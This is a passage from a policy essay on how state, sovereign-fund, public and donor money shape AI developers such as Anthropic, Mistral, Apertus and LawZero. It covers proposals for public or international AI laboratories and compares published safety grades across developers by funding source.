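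The exact percentages are mostly unknown. MGX is an unusual investor because its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (Quartz, 2026), and he is unlikely to keep the two roles entirely separate.

A developer has less say over who buys its existing shares than over who buys new ones. In 2024, when the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX was selling its Anthropic shares, Anthropic ruled out Saudi buyers on national security grounds. But a subsidiary of Mubadala, one of Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth funds, bought about $500 million of the shares.

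### Amodei's memo

In July 2025 Dario Amodei told Anthropic's staff in a private message that the company would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar after all. WIRED obtained the message for *Leaked Memo*.

His main reason was money. He estimated that the Middle East had $100 billion or more to invest and thought Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier without that money. Competitors were already taking Gulf money, so a refusal by Anthropic alone would not have kept Gulf rulers out of the industry.

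Amodei acknowledged that the investment would probably enrich "dictators" and said he was "not thrilled about it". But he concluded that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was "a pretty difficult principle to run a business on". He also feared that the hope of further investment would give the funds "soft power" over Anthropic, which is another form of the threat of non-renewal. He expected people to call the company hypocritical, and they had some grounds to because, as The Decoder pointed out, he had previously argued that democracies needed to set the terms on which powerful AI arrived.

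Amodei considered building large data centres in the Gulf funds' countries more dangerous than taking the funds' money, because an authoritarian government could gain power over the hardware. According to Particle.news' *Anthropic to Seek Gulf State Investments Despite Ethical Concerns*, Anthropic therefore planned to accept only narrow, purely financial investments and to refuse if the funds asked for more.

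The distinction between Gulf investment and Gulf data centres is a good one, because a shareholder is much easier to replace than a data centre. After its November listing, Anthropic could probably manage without more Gulf money. OpenAI has gone further by becoming a partner in a large data-centre campus that G42, an Emirati AI company, is building in Abu Dhabi. The UAE therefore has some leverage over OpenAI's compute as well as its funding.

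The memo's reasoning is more worrying than the investments, because seven months later Anthropic gave nearly the same reasons for dropping its implied promise to pause.

### Why a foreign state's money is different

A developer's own government can already tax it, regulate it, inspect it and buy from it, so owning shares in it adds little to the government's power. A foreign government has few of these powers over an American company, so its only leverage may be its shares, the prospect of more money and sites for data centres.

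A foreign state investor might also pass what it learns about how a new model works to an intelligence service or an allied country, whereas an ordinary investor might use it to trade shares. G42, one of MGX's founders, had business ties to China that worried American officials, and said in early 2024 that it had sold its Chinese investments. American voters could eventually respond if a president misused a government stake in OpenAI, but they can't vote on who governs Abu Dhabi.

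US law deals with part of this problem. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of government departments, can review even a small foreign stake in a company with sensitive technology if the investor gets a board seat, a say in important decisions or access to technical secrets. It generally does not review passive stakes. The narrow terms that Amodei wanted may therefore have spared Anthropic a review as well as limiting the funds' influence.

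The Gulf states would be poor allies for a developer in a dispute with the US government, even though foreign money could in theory make a developer more independent of its own government. These states need American export licences to buy advanced chips, so they have more to lose from offending the US government than an American pension fund does.

### Mistral and Apertus

France's public investment bank, Bpifrance, joined Mistral's first funding round in June 2023 and invested again in later ones, always as a minority shareholder beside private funds. Bpifrance, Mistral, Nvidia and Abu Dhabi's MGX are also partners in a planned data-centre campus near Paris. In January 2026 the French armed forces ministry announced an agreement to use Mistral's models. The French state is thus a shareholder, business partner and customer of Mistral, but there is no public evidence that it has used any of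 these roles to change how the company builds or tests its models.

Mistral may have influenced the French government rather than the reverse. In late 2023, France joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding European rules for general-purpose models and proposed codes of conduct instead. Mistral had lobbied for lighter rules, with help from Cédric O, a former French digital minister who had become its adviser and a shareholder. The French state's part ownership of Mistral may explain its leniency, but Germany took the same position without owning any of the company. Germany had a promising private developer of its own, Aleph Alpha, so national pride in a local company may be enough to make a government lenient.

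Switzerland went further and built a model with public money. In September 2025, the federal universities in Zurich and Lausanne and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus, whose larger version has 70 billion parameters. They trained it on about 15 trillion tokens using Alps, a public supercomputer. The programme behind Apertus, the Swiss AI Initiative, started with 20 million francs of public money and more than 10 million hours of chip time. If each hour was worth $2 to $3, the money and chip time together came to roughly $50 million. Anthropic spent about that much per day on short-term compute alone in the third quarter of 2026.

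Apertus is far more open than most models. Many developers, including DeepSeek and Mistral, let people download a model's parameters. The Swiss team also released its training data, code and intermediate versions of the model, so outsiders can check what it learned from and repeat the work. The team left out websites whose owners had asked AI companies not to copy them, even if they asked after the text was collected. It cannot take back downloaded copies of the model or make users follow its recommendation to install a filter for personal data and update it every six months.

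The model was well behind the frontier when it came out. Its training took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations by the usual rule of thumb, a sixth of what Meta had used for Llama 3.1 a year earlier. This was partly a choice, since the team wanted a transparent model that worked in many languages, including Romansh, but $50 million was also too little to build a frontier model.

### The case for public AI

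*Build AI by the People, for the People* (2023), by the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders, calls for a US government programme to build general-purpose models. They argue that voters could influence such a programme through their representatives and that small businesses and charities could build on its models. The government would not have to make its own chips or run its own data centres. They concede that political constraints and a lack of competition might make a public model worse and slower to develop, but they think wider access would justify this.

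They also rejected a compromise in which the government buys or licenses private models. A buyer does not see how the supplier trained the model and cannot change it. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon later showed how much a government can dislike these limits.

When they wrote, a single frontier training run cost more than $100 million, which almost any rich country could have afforded. Frontier development is now so expensive that few governments would consider paying for it. Their argument still works for a model like Apertus, which can serve the public without being at the frontier. It is weaker as a plan for controlling the most dangerous models, because private developers would still be building them.

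In *The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024), written for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university research programme, Ganesh Sitaraman and Alex Pascal made a more ambitious proposal. Under what they call public AI, the government would own and operate cloud computers, data and models, and would regulate private AI companies as it regulates utilities. They argued that a supplier might withhold an important service because its leaders disagreed with government policy. On safety, they wanted the government to have frontier models that public employees and independent researchers could inspect thoroughly. They also thought it would be better for a model's dangers to be discovered by publicly accountable officials than by company engineers with money at stake.

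Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing engineer who had worked at a US national laboratory before moving to the AI industry, argued in *A critique of the call for public AI* that the plan misjudged what governments can build. He called staffing the biggest obstacle. The plan assumed "more affordable mission-driven staff", but he argued that people who can build frontier models can earn far more elsewhere. Higher pay alone would not keep them, in his view, because they also want a clear mission and a workplace that supports its best people.

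Lockwood also accused the paper of ignoring how the government already works with industry. Contractors run national laboratories such as Oak Ridge, and companies build their supercomputers. Companies, universities and governments share much of the software that trains AI models. He thought that duplicating all this was pointless and that building frontier models to compete with the largest companies was "not tractable, full stop". He would rather the government earn the companies' trust and study their models with them.

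Lockwood is persuasive on cost and staffing, and both problems have grown since he wrote. Britain's AI Security Institute has hired senior researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so governments can attract some of these people, but the institute tests models rather than building them. Lockwood was less perceptive about suppliers. He asked when a major technology firm had ever withheld an important service over a policy disagreement, and could not picture a successful one doing so. Less than two years later, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms. It offered to help with a change of supplier, however, so the refusal was milder than what Sitaraman and Pascal feared.

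The Vanderbilt plan would also let the government avoid relying on outside developers that might refuse a bad order. Sitaraman and Pascal acknowledged that the US government had violated people's rights, and they wanted strict privacy rules and independent oversight for public AI. Those safeguards would have to restrain officials who control the laboratory's budget.

### A laboratory that no single country owns

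An international laboratory might avoid that problem. The usual model is CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments founded in 1954. Richer members pay more, but every member has one vote on the council, so the largest contributor cannot make decisions alone. CERN's founding treaty also bars it from military work and requires it to publish its results.

People who propose a "CERN for AI" want different things. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, suggested in 2025 that Europe and its partners spend €30 to €35 billion over three years on a laboratory for trustworthy AI. That total is about half of what Anthropic must pay under its contracts in a single year, so the laboratory would be a serious competitor but probably not the leader. A 2023 proposal by Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis would instead give one international laboratory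 a monopoly on the most advanced AI and ban such work everywhere else.

An international AI laboratory without a monopoly would add one more competitor to the race, though its members might stop racing one another. A monopoly would end the race if every country obeyed the ban on other developers, but the United States and China would both have to give up their own, and whoever ran the laboratory would have enormous power. CERN can safely publish its measurements, but an AI laboratory would have to keep a powerful model's parameters secret because anyone who obtained them could misuse the model. This secrecy would make the laboratory harder for the public to judge.

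### LawZero

In June 2025 Yoshua Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal that relies on donors rather than investors or revenue. He expected its initial funding of about $30 million to pay for roughly 18 months of research, while Anthropic took in that much every four hours in the third quarter of 2026.

LawZero is working on what Bengio calls Scientist AI, a system that would explain and predict but have no goals of its own. It could, for instance, estimate the chance that another AI system's proposed action would cause harm and block the action if that chance was too high. A company could sell such a filter, but investors would probably prefer an agent that does paid work. Donors can fund the idea for longer without needing it to earn money.

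LawZero still has private donors, including Jaan Tallinn, who made his fortune in software and led Anthropic's first large funding round. Schneier and Sanders warned that "fickle donors" can abandon a non-profit, and a few donors who provide most of its budget have a lot of leverage. LawZero also planned to start from openly available models, so it depends on companies and governments that can afford to train them. If LawZero found a way to make frontier models safer, it would still have to persuade their developers to use it.

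### Do publicly funded developers take more care?

The best comparison of safety practices is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026). The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI and donates to LawZero, asked seven experts to grade nine companies on areas such as testing, safety frameworks and whistleblower protection. A score of 4 is an A.

| Project | Public money | Control that came with it | Safety record |
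| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | None until June 2026; since then a national fund and state-owned companies | A vote for the national fund, but far too small to overrule the founder | No published safety framework; 0.47, an F |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 3 billion yuan from local state investors in seven months of 2025 | At least 4.9 percent of the shares | No published safety framework; 0.88, a D− |
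| Mistral | Minority investments by Bpifrance | None known | Advised to publish a full safety framework; 0.33, an F |
| Apertus | Almost all of its funding | Public institutions own and run it | Data, code and test results published; not graded |
| LawZero | None at its launch | None | Publishes research and sells no model; not graded |

Anthropic scored highest with 2.66, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. xAI, which is also American and private, scored 0.65, below Zhipu, so these scores are not good evidence that private funding makes developers more careful. The gap between Anthropic and xAI is about five times the gap between Zhipu and DeepSeek, so something other than public money explains most of the variation.

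A hedge fund still owned DeepSeek when the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, before the company's first outside funding round closed, so its F isn't evidence about state ownership either. Zhipu, which has state investors, scored a little higher, but it also answered the institute's questionnaire, which DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. Some of the difference may therefore come from Zhipu's willingness to respond.

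The Future of Life Institute attributes the Chinese companies' grades largely to China's regulations rather than to their own efforts, and it criticises them for leaving the most serious dangers to the government. Mistral and Zhipu both promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, but neither had published one that satisfied the institute. Mistral's shareholders include a European government and Zhipu's include several Chinese cities, but evidently none of these investors made keeping the promise a condition of their funding.

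Differences in capability also make the comparison harder. A developer has little reason to publish elaborate safeguards against bioweapons if its model could not help anyone make one. Apertus may have needed fewer precautions than Claude because it was less capable. The leading American developers have the most dangerous models, the most money for testing and the most journalists watching them, all of which would encourage them to publish more, whoever funded them.

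A better test would follow one developer through a change of funding while its country and laws stayed the same. DeepSeek is now close to such a case because it has new state investors. If it publishes a safety framework in the next year or two, those investors might have asked for one. But the reason could also be its first private investors, a possible stock-market listing or its more capable models.
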